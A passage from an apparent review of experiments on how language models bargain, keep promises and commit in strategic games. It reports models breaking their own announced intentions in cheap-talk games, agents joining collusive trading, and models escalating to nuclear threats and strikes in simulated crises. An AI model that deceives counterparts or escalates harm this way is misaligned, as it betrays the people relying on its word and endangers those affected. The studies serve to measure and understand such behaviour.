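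In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) used a repeated version of a game-show dilemma in which two players share a prize if both choose "split", but a lone "stealer" takes it all. The small models phi4 and Ministral 3 cooperated consistently, while Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 varied more. Prosocial and principled personas cooperated most consistently, and analytical ones were more likely to exploit the other player. Being analytical is a way of thinking rather than a goal, so it should not itself make a player greedier, but it might make a player quicker to notice that stealing can win more. The experiment can't separate that effect from a stereotype of analytical people as cold.

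Personas can also make a model's choices insensitive to the payoffs. Fan and colleagues offered Llama 3.3 70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a coin flip for a prize that varied in size. With no persona, it switched to the coin flip once the prize reached about 125 tokens. Describing the model as "barely risky" changed nothing, but describing it as "slightly risky" made it start taking the coin flip when the prize was only 20 to 25 tokens. No taste for risk can justify this, because even winning the coin flip yields less than the sure option. The persona legitimately changed the goal, but the model then responded to the persona's wording instead of working out which option a risk-taker would prefer.

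Wang and colleagues found no such breakdown with personas based on demographics and occupations. They gave four models 25 budget decisions and scored how well the choices fitted a stable set of preferences. None of 112 comparisons showed a significant effect of the persona on this score, although personas often changed what the same models did in games. A persona can therefore change a model's apparent preferences while the model's choices remain consistent with one another. Consistency doesn't make the change appropriate, since a player's gender is no reason to accept a different offer.

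Emotional prompts can have equally blunt effects. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on choices between gambles and sure payments. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3 4B normally gambled when the gamble's average payoff was higher than the sure payment. When a prompt told it to simulate fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent in neutral conditions but more responsive to emotional prompts, because a model can use its reasoning to justify the emotion it was told to show.

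The distinction also matters for commitment restraint. If a company deploys a model as "a tough negotiator", the model has a legitimate reason to ask for more, but not to lock in a demand before learning whether the other side has done the same. None of these experiments tests whether models given such a role can ask for more without also locking in a demand this way.

### Why wording is harder to isolate in open negotiation

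An experimenter can rename an option in a matrix game without changing the game. In a negotiation, what the parties say is part of how they bargain, so rewording it can change the game. A seller who says "I have another buyer" may be telling the truth, bluffing or applying pressure, and a sensible counterpart will take the claim into account. An opening price also carries information, since a seller who asks for more may have a higher minimum.

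There is usually no single correct outcome either. If a seller will take no less than $225,000 and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. If a change of wording moves the price from $228,000 to $231,000, the shift doesn't show which price, if either, was a mistake. When both sides are language models, a small difference in one opening message changes the replies that follow, so the final price depends on the whole exchange.

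Early work on tone includes experiments on NegotiationArena, a platform with ultimatum, trading and price-haggling games (Bianchi and colleagues, 2024). *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that behavioural cues on this platform raised an agent's payoff by up to 20%, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) mentions aggression as one such tactic. But an aggressive message is a bargaining move, and a counterpart who gives way to it may reasonably have concluded that the sender will walk out, so the higher payoff may not be due to tone alone.

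### The pull of the opening offer

Cosentino and colleagues studied whether models use what they know about the other side. Two copies of Qwen3 235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly chosen priorities, and some agents also received a ranked summary of the other side's. Judging by their written reasoning, informed buyers could identify the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy by the middle of the talks.

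Telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities lowered the seller's average score from 0.45 to 0.40 and raised the buyer's from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the point of walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The sellers used the information to give buyers what they wanted, usually without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the price was within $1,000 of what it was when the buyer gave way. The sellers' apparent restraint may be weak bargaining, since they were supposed to be pursuing their own priorities.

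In 123 deals for one type of car, the final price closely followed the opening price and had little relation to how much price mattered to either side. This is only a correlation, because the experimenters did not set the opening prices. Requiring agents to write down what they would concede and what they wanted in exchange did not make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents, it raised the share of talks that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%.

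*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) provides better evidence that opening offers cause the difference. In its experiment, a seller opened at either $550 or $520 for the same camera, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. This could be anchoring, in which an opening number pulls later judgements towards it more than it should. But a buyer who doesn't know the seller's minimum may have good reason to raise its estimate of that minimum after a higher opening.

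Opening offers sometimes reflect private information. In the supply-chain talks in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with different private circumstances opened with different offers, and buyers' openings predicted the final terms better than sellers' openings did. When the seller went first, the correlation between opening and final terms was only 0.16 for quantity and 0.38 for payment.

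In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models haggled over groceries for up to six rounds. Each side had a private limit, and the experimenters varied who knew the other's limit. Newer models produced a result that this information can't explain. The table shows the average share of the available gain that each side received. The two shares can add up to less than 100% because some talks failed.

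| Who knows both limits | Claude Opus 4.7: buyer, seller | GPT-5.5: buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 56%, 44% | 50%, 50% |
| Only the seller | 69%, 28% | 59%, 41% |
| Only the buyer | 35%, 64% | 33%, 67% |

Game theory predicts that the better-informed side can take most of the gain, but here it got the smaller share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, because the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side moved towards it. The informed side already knew the other's limit, so the opening offer could at most have been a sign of how stubborn the other side would be.

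The models responded to what each player knew, which is part of a game's strategic structure, but in the opposite direction from the one theory predicts. A model that concedes to whoever names an extreme number first would be easy to exploit, even if its deals look fair when both sides are well informed.

### Words, numbers and market facts

Shah and colleagues compared negotiations in ordinary language with ones that used only numbers. A house was for sale at an asking price of $240,000. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times.

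In a second experiment, the models negotiated in ordinary language under different degrees of bargaining power. A strong seller was in no hurry and had other interested buyers, while a weak seller wanted to get rid of the house during a recession. The prompts either included or left out a description of the house and the prices of three nearby sales. The table shows the median price in thousands of dollars.

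| Model | Ordinary language | Numbers only | Strong seller, with facts | Strong seller, no facts | Weak seller, with facts | Weak seller, no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 232.5 | 225.0 | 232.5 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 228.5 | 228.0 | 235.0 | 232.5 | 235.0 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 226.0 | 226.3 | 225.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 |

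Final prices in this task depended little on whether the models could talk, since preventing them from talking changed the median price by at most $500. People who played the same game settled at $230,000 with or without talking. The comparison doesn't show how a different tone would affect the models' prices.

Adding the market facts raised some prices by as much as $10,000. The facts were relevant to the house's value, so this isn't evidence of surface sensitivity. The house had 1,846 square feet. Of the houses sold nearby, the next smaller had 1,715 square feet and sold for $213,300, and the next larger had 1,875 and sold for $233,600. Linear interpolation between them gives a value of about $229,900. Moving from $225,000 towards $230,000 is therefore reasonable, though a price of $235,000 overshoots that estimate.

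The lack of response to bargaining power is harder to defend. Three of the models reached the same median price for strong and weak sellers, and o4-mini got $8,700 more for the weak seller than for the strong one when it had the market facts. A seller who badly wants a deal should be more willing to concede, even though the buyer couldn't see how desperate the seller was and the seller's minimum was the same in both cases.

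Many final prices were exactly $225,000, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a failure to work out the range of possible deals. A simpler explanation may be that the buyers held out for the number in their instructions, since the prompts for both strong and weak buyers name $225,000 as the target price. If so, the wording of the goal affected the price more than what the two sides said to each other.

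### Designs that isolate wording

To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter must keep the facts, the private limits and the counterpart's moves fixed. Sinha and colleagues' paraphrases come close, but both players in their games could adapt to each other, so a small initial difference could grow. Numbers-only bargaining removes a channel of communication instead of rewording the messages. Changing an opening price or telling one side about the other's limit also goes beyond wording, because the first changes a move and the second changes what a player knows.

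*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) used a tighter design, though in a trading simulation rather than a negotiation. A long-running agent received six requests to join in collusive trading, always in the same order. The trading instructions were identical, but the counterparty was framed in terms of either losses or gains. The agent went along in 15 of 60 cases with the loss framing and 6 of 60 with the gain framing. The difference remained after controlling for the position the agent held when the request arrived. Negotiation researchers could similarly script the counterpart's offers and change only the tone of the messages around them.

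Frontier models can now negotiate well. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 took 60% of the available gain when it haggled with business-school students over the price of a property, and it roughly matched them in a job negotiation with seven issues. These results don't establish whether a model's restraint holds when the wording changes.

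## Tests of how models treat binding commitments, promises and threats

None of the bargainers in those negotiation studies could bind themselves. Other recent experiments come closer to testing commitment restraint by presenting models with messages, contracts, promises or threats. They help show whether a model recognises a binding move by its consequences or by its wording.

No experiment below covers all four cells of the test described earlier. Most record whether models cooperate, keep their word or attack, and none measures whether a model waits before binding itself.

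### The same contract in four styles

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for advice in 1,535 high-stakes stories, each built on one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them faster, while a rival state faces the same choice.

The experimenters then added a short passage to each story for six of the models. In some versions the other side sent a message saying what it would do, and in others it signed a contract to do it. Each passage was written in four styles.

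| Style | Message | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | The other party intends to take the action, in line with its values | A binding agreement with monitoring and large penalties |
| Formal | An official communication confirms a "commitment" to the action | A legally binding covenant with verification and enforceable damages |
| Credibility | A party with a strong record of keeping its word states a firm intention | A contract backed by a record of compliance and a trusted third party |
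| Moral | A "sincere commitment", presented as the ethical choice | A "contractual promise", presented as a matter of integrity |

These styles imply different expected payoffs. The moral contract mentions no penalties or monitoring, so a careful reader might trust it less than the formal one. The credibility message adds a track record, which is a good reason to believe it. A model that reacted differently to these styles could therefore be responding to real differences in how far it can rely on the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had the best results with every style.

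Comparing messages with contracts is more informative, especially in Chicken, where 6% of games ended in a crash without either. The rate rose to 26% when each driver received a message that the other would swerve, and to 38% when each read that the other had signed a contract to swerve.

Going straight is a selfish driver's best reply to someone who can only swerve, though Cobben and colleagues describe the result as a backfire. The crashes happened because the experimenters asked the same model to advise both drivers, told it each time that the other driver had a contract to swerve, and then combined the two answers. A contract that actually bound the drivers would have prevented these crashes.

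Messages raised the crash rate by 20 percentage points, a little less than the 32 points for contracts. One would expect messages to have a smaller effect if models take enforcement into account, because a driver who has only announced a swerve may still go straight. But the contract passages also contain more legal vocabulary, so the gap could come from words such as "binding" instead of the penalties behind them. Testing a message with a contract's vocabulary but no enforcement would help to separate the two explanations.

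A mediator's nonbinding advice to the model to cooperate had the largest effect. It raised the share of socially best outcomes across all six games by 31 points from a baseline of 62%, compared with 3 points for contracts. Following a mediator makes sense in games where both sides mainly want to coordinate, since the advice can work as a focal point. In a prisoner's dilemma, the advice gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. The mediator passage also specifies the model's own action, while the contract passage specifies only the other side's, so part of the effect may be compliance with a suggestion.

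Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories and left only a table of payoffs with options called "Action A" and "Action B". In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation fell from 98% of games to essentially zero, and most other models also defected almost every time. The stories describe harm to patients, voters and civilians, so the models had reasons to cooperate that the table lacked.

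In Chicken, removing the story barely changed the average result, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached the socially best outcome 94% of the time, up from 92%. This is mildly encouraging for commitment restraint, because the game of locking in a demand or waiting has the same structure as Chicken. Some models still changed a lot, with Grok 4.1 Fast rising from 54% to 92% and the small Llama 3.2 3B falling from 71% to 24%.

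The word "commit" can also describe the restrained option. The defence minister must choose whether "to commit our side to verifiable limits" or to accelerate, so a model that favours options containing the word would look cooperative. In a commitment race, the same habit would make it commit too early.

### Promises that models make themselves

The experimenters wrote the promises in *GT-HARMBENCH*, but the models wrote their own in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five agents played ten rounds of a game together. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended action to the group, heard the others' announcements, and then privately chose an action. Nothing enforced the announcements, so they were cheap talk.

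The table shows the percentage of decisions in which an agent's action differed from its announcement when all five agents used the same model. Each figure covers 1,000 decisions.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| Going to a bar that is fun only when uncrowded | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
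| Volunteering so that others needn't | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Contributing to a shared pot | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Joint project limited by the lowest effort | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The 0% and 98.6% that Shi and colleagues report as the range for a single model come from two different models, Claude and Llama. The range within each model is still wide, at 62 points for Claude, 81 for GPT-5.2 and 88 for Llama. Since the procedure and most of the prompt stayed the same, much of this variation probably comes from the games themselves, as one would expect if a player keeps a promise when doing so benefits it. In the joint project, an agent that expects the others to work at full effort earns most by doing the same, and Claude never broke its word there.

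Models can also break their announcements in ways that benefit the group. When five diners split the bill, ordering the expensive dish gains a diner $3.80 whatever the others order, but everyone is better off if all five order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, so its agents earned $2.99 each on average, while GPT-5.2's earned $2.00.

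Honesty can also improve while cooperation disappears, so the rate of broken promises doesn't measure cooperative restraint. In the shared-pot game, GPT-5.2's actions differed from its announcements 97% of the time in the first round but only 5% in the last. By then its agents were contributing almost nothing and announcing this truthfully. Claude's rate fell sooner, from 100% to 17% by the second round, but its earnings imply an average contribution of about two of its five tokens in the last round.

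The bar game comes closest to a commitment race. Each agent who goes to the bar earns $10 if at most two of the five agents go, and loses $5 if more do. If two agents could convincingly commit to going, the other three would do best by staying home, so agents would benefit from being among the first to commit. Llama's agents nearly always announced that they would go, then stayed home as they had privately planned and earned nothing. If those announcements had been binding, all five would have gone and lost $5 each.

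Llama may have made these claims only because it could abandon them. Repeating the game with enforced announcements would show whether it still makes them, and would measure commitment restraint directly. Without that comparison, the experiment can't establish whether any of the models distinguishes binding announcements from non-binding ones.

In most of the games with high rates of broken announcements, agents had already written in their private plans that they would announce one thing and do another. The prompts may have encouraged this. Shi and colleagues told agents that the plan was "PRIVATE" and later asked for their "ACTUAL action" (capitals in the original), an emphasis that suggests announcements and actions are likely to differ. They used this emphasis throughout, so its effect is unknown.

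Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. One Llama agent sharing a restaurant bill with four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 per round when it announced first, while the others earned $2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. Llama did worse in both groups when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The researchers conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

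Llama may simply be inclined to order the cheap dish. In all-Llama groups, it did so even after the others announced the expensive one, when a player who took those announcements as binding would have little reason to be generous. Other results from the mixed groups also fit poorly with the explanation that the models disagree about what an announcement means. When Llama announced first among Claude agents, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, and their orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, they earned $2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. The models clearly behave differently in mixed groups, but the evidence that they interpret announcements differently is weaker.

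### Nuclear threats and a change of deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides publicly signalled a non-binding intention and then simultaneously chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude explicitly discussed commitment in its reasoning in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. But more discussion of commitment did not go with more restraint, since Claude also threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64% of its games, more often than either rival. Claude also did not treat its own signals as limits. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but its mid-level actions were more aggressive than its signals 70% of the time.

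Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, which include signalling as well as strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the crisis in the game had a known end, as the table shows. The escalation scale runs up to 1,000, which means all-out nuclear war.

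| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median highest escalation | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 appeared restrained in crises without a deadline but less so in crises with one, so testing only the first kind would have been misleading. The change is not in itself surface sensitivity, because a deadline is part of a game's strategic structure. Without one, a side that loses ground may recover it later, and holding back keeps its options open. On the last turn, a side can no longer recover lost ground later, and its rival can no longer respond. The change may still be the wrong response, and it is alarming if the developers hoped that the restraint would hold under pressure.

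The size of the change is hard to attribute to the deadline alone because, as Payne notes, each deadline was tied to a particular scenario. Games with deadlines included stories about a regime fighting for survival and a feared first strike, while games without them included disputes over an alliance and a rising power. Words such as "survival" and the higher stakes they describe may also have contributed. Testing the same story with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

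GPT-5.2 did stop short of choosing all-out nuclear war. Both of its all-out wars happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. In one case it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. This restraint concerned how much harm to do. Most of the model's escalation came late and under pressure, so the games give little evidence of whether it would hold off from a binding commitment until it had thought it through.

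### A known final round, with the words unchanged

A simpler experiment isolates the effect of knowing when a game will end. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had each of four models play against copies of itself. On every turn, each player chose ATTACK or DO_NOTHING, and the first attack ended the game. The outcomes were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so attacking a peaceful player was best and being attacked while peaceful was worst.

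Games lasted at most ten rounds. In the basic version, the players didn't know the number of rounds, and in another version they knew it was exactly ten. A further version added a third player, and another allowed public messages. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack, for all four models combined and for Anthropic's Sonnet alone.

| Version | All four models | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
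| Unknown number of rounds | 65.0 | 0 |
| Exactly ten rounds | 100.0 | 100 |
| Three players | 81.3 | 30 |
| Public messages | 42.5 | 0 |

Announcing the number of rounds raised the attack rate by 35 percentage points overall and by 100 for Sonnet, although the story and the options stayed the same. The models therefore responded strongly to the game's structure, and in the direction that theory predicts. If both players expect an attack in round ten, the last round, neither has a reason to hold back in round nine, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Three quarters of the games with an announced length ended in the first round.

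The models may have recognised a textbook case instead of working out the argument. Gemini, for example, used the standard term for this reasoning, "backward induction". Ong's flipped prisoner's dilemma showed that older models can repeat familiar advice even when the payoffs no longer support it. Chupilkin did not test a version where knowing the last round should make no difference.

The names of the options may also have influenced the players. ATTACK sounds hostile and DO_NOTHING sounds harmless, and the players never saw other names. Sonnet kept the peace in every game of the basic version, which could reflect its view of a long game or a reluctance to pick anything called ATTACK. If it was reluctance, a known final round overcame it every time. The paper checks that the results hold within each model and don't depend on any single model, but these checks reuse the same games, so they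 can't detect an effect of wording.

The timing of the attacks also casts doubt on whether reading promises made players more restrained. Players chose their first action and wrote their first message at the same time, so they couldn't read anything from the other side until round two. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in round one, as did 33 of the 34 in the version with messages. Nearly all the drop in attacks therefore happened before anyone had read a promise. Players may have held back because they expected to build trust later, which would be a sensible response to being able to send messages. The mention of public messages may also have made the game sound more cooperative.

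The other player learns of an attack only when the game is over, so the attack can't influence what they do. Attacking is therefore irreversible but not a binding commitment in the sense that matters for a commitment race, and these results concern cooperative restraint.

### Cheap talk and the letter A

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, varied the story more thoroughly. They had each of four small open models play a copy of itself in ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, the stag hunt and Harmony, where cooperating always gives the higher payoff. They placed each game in six settings, such as business, team and international relations. In half the games, the players exchanged non-binding, one-sentence messages before each move.

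The messages made play much steadier. Without them, a player changed its move between rounds 64% of the time on average, compared with 19% with them. Of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became significantly steadier. Five became significantly less steady, and those five were all in the social or team settings. The same kind of promise can therefore make play more or less steady depending on the surrounding story.

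A player who defects in every round is perfectly steady, so steady play doesn't demonstrate restraint. However, the players chose option A about 18 to 23 percentage points more often when they could exchange messages, and A was the cooperative option in all four games. The increase could reflect more cooperation or a stronger preference for the letter A. Some experiments described earlier found that models favour A or the first option. Calling the cooperative option B in half the games would distinguish the two explanations.

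The two models that changed most had also played very oddly without messages. Qwen 2.5 7B switched its choice every round in 92% of those runs, and Granite 3.3 8B did so in 83%. They did this even in Harmony, where a player should always choose A. A message seems to interrupt this alternation, but that is weak evidence that either model understands what a promise is worth. Lorè and colleagues never enforced the messages, so their experiment can't show whether the models would distinguish a promise from a contract.

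### A planned test of irreversible commitments

In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes to test restraint about commitments more directly, by evaluating whether models endorse irreversible commitments and whether they make them without deliberating first.

Failing to deliberate and endorsing an irreversible commitment are separate failures. In the earlier example, two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. A model that advises locking in at once, without considering the rival, has failed to deliberate. Another model might estimate a 10% chance that the rival will lock in, compare the payoffs and then advise locking in. It has deliberated but still endorsed an irreversible commitment, and with the payoffs used earlier, its advice is even correct for a single AI acting alone. An evaluation that only counted endorsements would give the two models the same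 score.

A model's stated opinion may also be a poor guide to what it would do. In 28% of its decisions in the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 announced the same action it had privately planned and then did something else. An evaluation could give the model a binding option in a game and record whether it uses the option before or after learning about its rival. As in the four-cell test, the evaluation would have to vary the names of the options and the penalty for withdrawing, and it should include some cases that reward an early commitment.

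The Center itself doubts how well findings about current models will transfer to future systems. Even small updates can change how a model plays. In tests by Cobben and colleagues, mutual cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas rose from 44% with GPT-5.1 to 59% with GPT-5.2, while the share of stag hunts that reached the best outcome fell from 55% to 31%.

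## Training experiments: does learned restraint follow the label or the situation?

The experiments so far tested models roughly as their developers released them. Other studies have trained models on games or example cases, then changed the names, the game or the setting to see what carries over. These studies trained cooperative restraint, ethical behaviour, bargaining skill or responses to threats, but not commitment restraint.

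### A rule learned from one game

Several later studies build on an experiment that Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The three researchers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They called the cooperative option "action1" and the other "action2". These names have no moral meaning, so the model couldn't rely on the link between the word "Cooperate" and cooperating that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found in other models.

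One version of the training used a rule against betrayal:

*reward = −3 if the model defects and its partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0*

Another version used the joint payoff:

*reward = the model's points + its partner's points*

The betrayal rule depends only on the partner's last move, and the joint-payoff rule only on the points. But in a prisoner's dilemma where action1 is the cooperative move, a model can satisfy both rules by always choosing action1. It never betrays a cooperator, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it always gets the higher joint payoff, which is 6 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if the partner defects. A high training score therefore can't show whether the model has learned one of these rules or has only learned to choose action1.

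Adding the model's own points to the betrayal penalty removes this ambiguity. If the partner cooperated in the last round, defecting earns 5 − 3 = 2 when the partner cooperates again and 1 − 3 = −2 when it doesn't, while cooperating earns 3 or 0, so cooperating is better either way. If the partner defected in the last round, there is no penalty, and defecting is better either way. Maximising each round's reward now requires a choice that depends on the partner's last move, and always picking action1 earns less reward. Tennant and colleagues also used a combined reward of this kind.

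### What the transfer tests rule out

After training, Tennant and colleagues renamed the options "action3" and "action4", and the model still followed the betrayal rule. So it had not just memorised the two labels used in training. It could still have learned to prefer a position in the prompt, such as the option described first, if the options always appeared in the same order.

The betrayal rule also carried over to four other two-player games, so the model's behaviour wasn't tied to the exact payoffs it trained on. But the rule doesn't depend on payoffs, so a model can follow it in a new game without reading them.

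The joint-payoff rule does require reading the payoffs, and training on it failed to transfer. In one test game, the players get 1 point each if both cooperate and 4 each if both choose the other option, for totals of 2 and 8. The model trained on joint payoff kept cooperating. It seems to have learned to choose whichever option served as cooperation rather than to add up the points.

In the token-swap test, the experimenters exchange the two names after training, so that action1 now defects and action2 cooperates. A model that follows the situation will switch words to make the same moves as before, while one that follows the words will keep saying action1 and so make the opposite moves. In the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, swapping the names changed how the models behaved, which suggests that the trained words still had some influence. The test with new names couldn't have revealed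 this, because the models had not been trained on action3 and action4.

The table shows what three simple habits would produce in each test if the options stay in the same positions in the prompt. All three habits earn the maximum score for joint payoff in training.

| Habit learned in training | New names | Trained names swapped | Game paying 1 each or 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the word "action1" | No guidance | Defects | Takes 1 each |
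| Choose the option in the first place | Cooperates | Cooperates | Takes 1 each |
| Choose the option with the higher total | Cooperates | Cooperates | Takes 4 each |

None of these habits explains all the results. The transfer to new names suggests that the model learned something more general than a preference for a particular word. But the token swap shows that the words mattered, and the last game shows that the model was not comparing totals. A trained model may well combine a partly general rule with habits tied to particular words.

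Tennant and colleagues also used reworded versions of the dilemma and unrelated prompts. Rewording can show whether a learned rule depends on the exact wording of the training prompt. Unrelated prompts can show whether training had a broader side effect. A model that favours "action1" when nobody is playing a game has learned to prefer that word, rather than a way of treating a partner.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test scenarios were too similar, and the training too long, to prove that the models had generalised. This is a fair objection to any claim about behaviour outside small matrix games. It is a weaker objection to the negative results, since a model that fails to add up points in a similar game is unlikely to do better in an unfamiliar one.

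### GPT-4o after 400 worked examples

A larger model and more varied payoffs might produce a more general rule. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. Each version learned from 400 examples, all with different payoffs.

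The selfish version learned to maximise its own points. The moral version gave equal weight to its own points and to what it would earn if both players used its strategy. Lu and colleagues call this Kantian, after Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

The examples contained worked calculations. In one, the first mover chooses between "LEFT" (cooperate) and "RIGHT" (defect). Each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. The example assumes that the second player will cooperate 28% of the time after LEFT and 11% of the time after RIGHT. The first mover's average payoff is therefore 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 for LEFT and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for RIGHT, so even a selfish player should cooperate when moving first. When moving second, a selfish player should always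 defect.

Lu and colleagues tested the models on six versions each of this dilemma, a trust game, and an ultimatum game, with 50 runs per version. In this trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. The table shows average percentages, including results from an earlier experiment with people.

| Choice | People | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
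|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Dilemma: returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust game: invests | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: shares the proceeds | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

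Training clearly changed how GPT-4o played the dilemma, whereas telling the untrained model to be selfish or Kantian had left its cooperation high. But the selfish version didn't always follow the calculation it was trained on. It cooperated first in every run of all six dilemmas, although under the assumptions in its training examples, cooperating first earns more on average in only one of the six. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, for example, cooperating first earns an average of 19.8 under those assumptions, and defecting earns 23.3.

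Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of training examples was responsible. They had included many games in which cooperating first was best, to make the selfish version easy to distinguish from other types of player. The model seems to have learned to cooperate on the first move without learning when it should. The tests also limited answers to 20 characters, so the model couldn't write out the calculation that its training examples contained.

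The first moves in the other two games can't show whether the training transferred, because GPT-4o already invested and offered equal splits almost every time before training. The second moves are more informative. In one dilemma, the second player chooses between 65 points each and 90 for itself and 10 for its partner. The selfish version always took the 90. In one of the trust games, it chose between 60 points each and the same 90/10 split. A selfish player should take the 90 there too, but the selfish version shared in 66% of runs.

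In the trust game, the selfish version also shared more often when it had more to gain by keeping the proceeds, the opposite of what selfishness would predict. It shared in 33% of runs when keeping them would have earned it 80 points, and in 77% when keeping them would have earned 90. Keeping the 90 would have left the partner with 10 points instead of 20, but a selfish player shouldn't care about that.

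In the ultimatum game, training made the selfish version act less selfishly. The lowest offer in the test was 15 points and a rejection left each side with 10, so a selfish player should accept every offer. The selfish version accepted all offers of 40 or 35, but only 24% of offers of 25 and none of the offers of 15. Untrained GPT-4o had accepted 54% of the offers of 15. The moral version accepted even fewer offers overall than the selfish version, although Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player should accept any offer.

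The moral version's results are more encouraging in the dilemma itself. The model cooperated after the other player cooperated in every run of five games, but in only 32% of runs of the sixth. The sixth was the only game where mutual cooperation gave each player less (45) than the average of the two players' payoffs when one exploits the other (50). If everyone followed the same strategy and was equally likely to move first, exploitation would give a higher average payoff, so this drop fits the training goal. However, the model also cooperated after defection in 38% of runs of this game, which doesn't follow from the goal, so it may have been partly confused.

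*MoralReason* also criticises earlier work by Tennant and colleagues and by Lu, Chen and Hansen for training models' answers while ignoring their reasoning. That criticism doesn't fit the 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues, whose examples contain full calculations. The calculations still didn't give GPT-4o a reliable method for games with a different story and sequence of moves.

### A change of instructions in a pricing game

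Lu and colleagues also had their models set prices for two competing firms, with the same costs and customer demand throughout. One set of instructions stressed protecting long-run profit, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise the firms' combined profit was 1.93.

Prices differed between the two sets of instructions most for untrained GPT-4o and least for the moral version. When the instructions encouraged exploration, the moral version often priced slightly below 1.47. Training can therefore make a model less sensitive to how someone describes a task, even a task quite unlike the training games.

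But the instructions also gave different advice about what to aim for, so some of the difference in prices was appropriate. The moral version also changed its prices less within a run, which suggests it may have become less responsive in general. The experiment had only three runs of 300 rounds for each combination of instructions and model pair.

### Which practice games carry over

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* compares more kinds of practice. Researchers trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on six negotiation tasks, then tested every copy on all six. The table shows some of the results, scored so that 1 is the best outcome for the model's own side.

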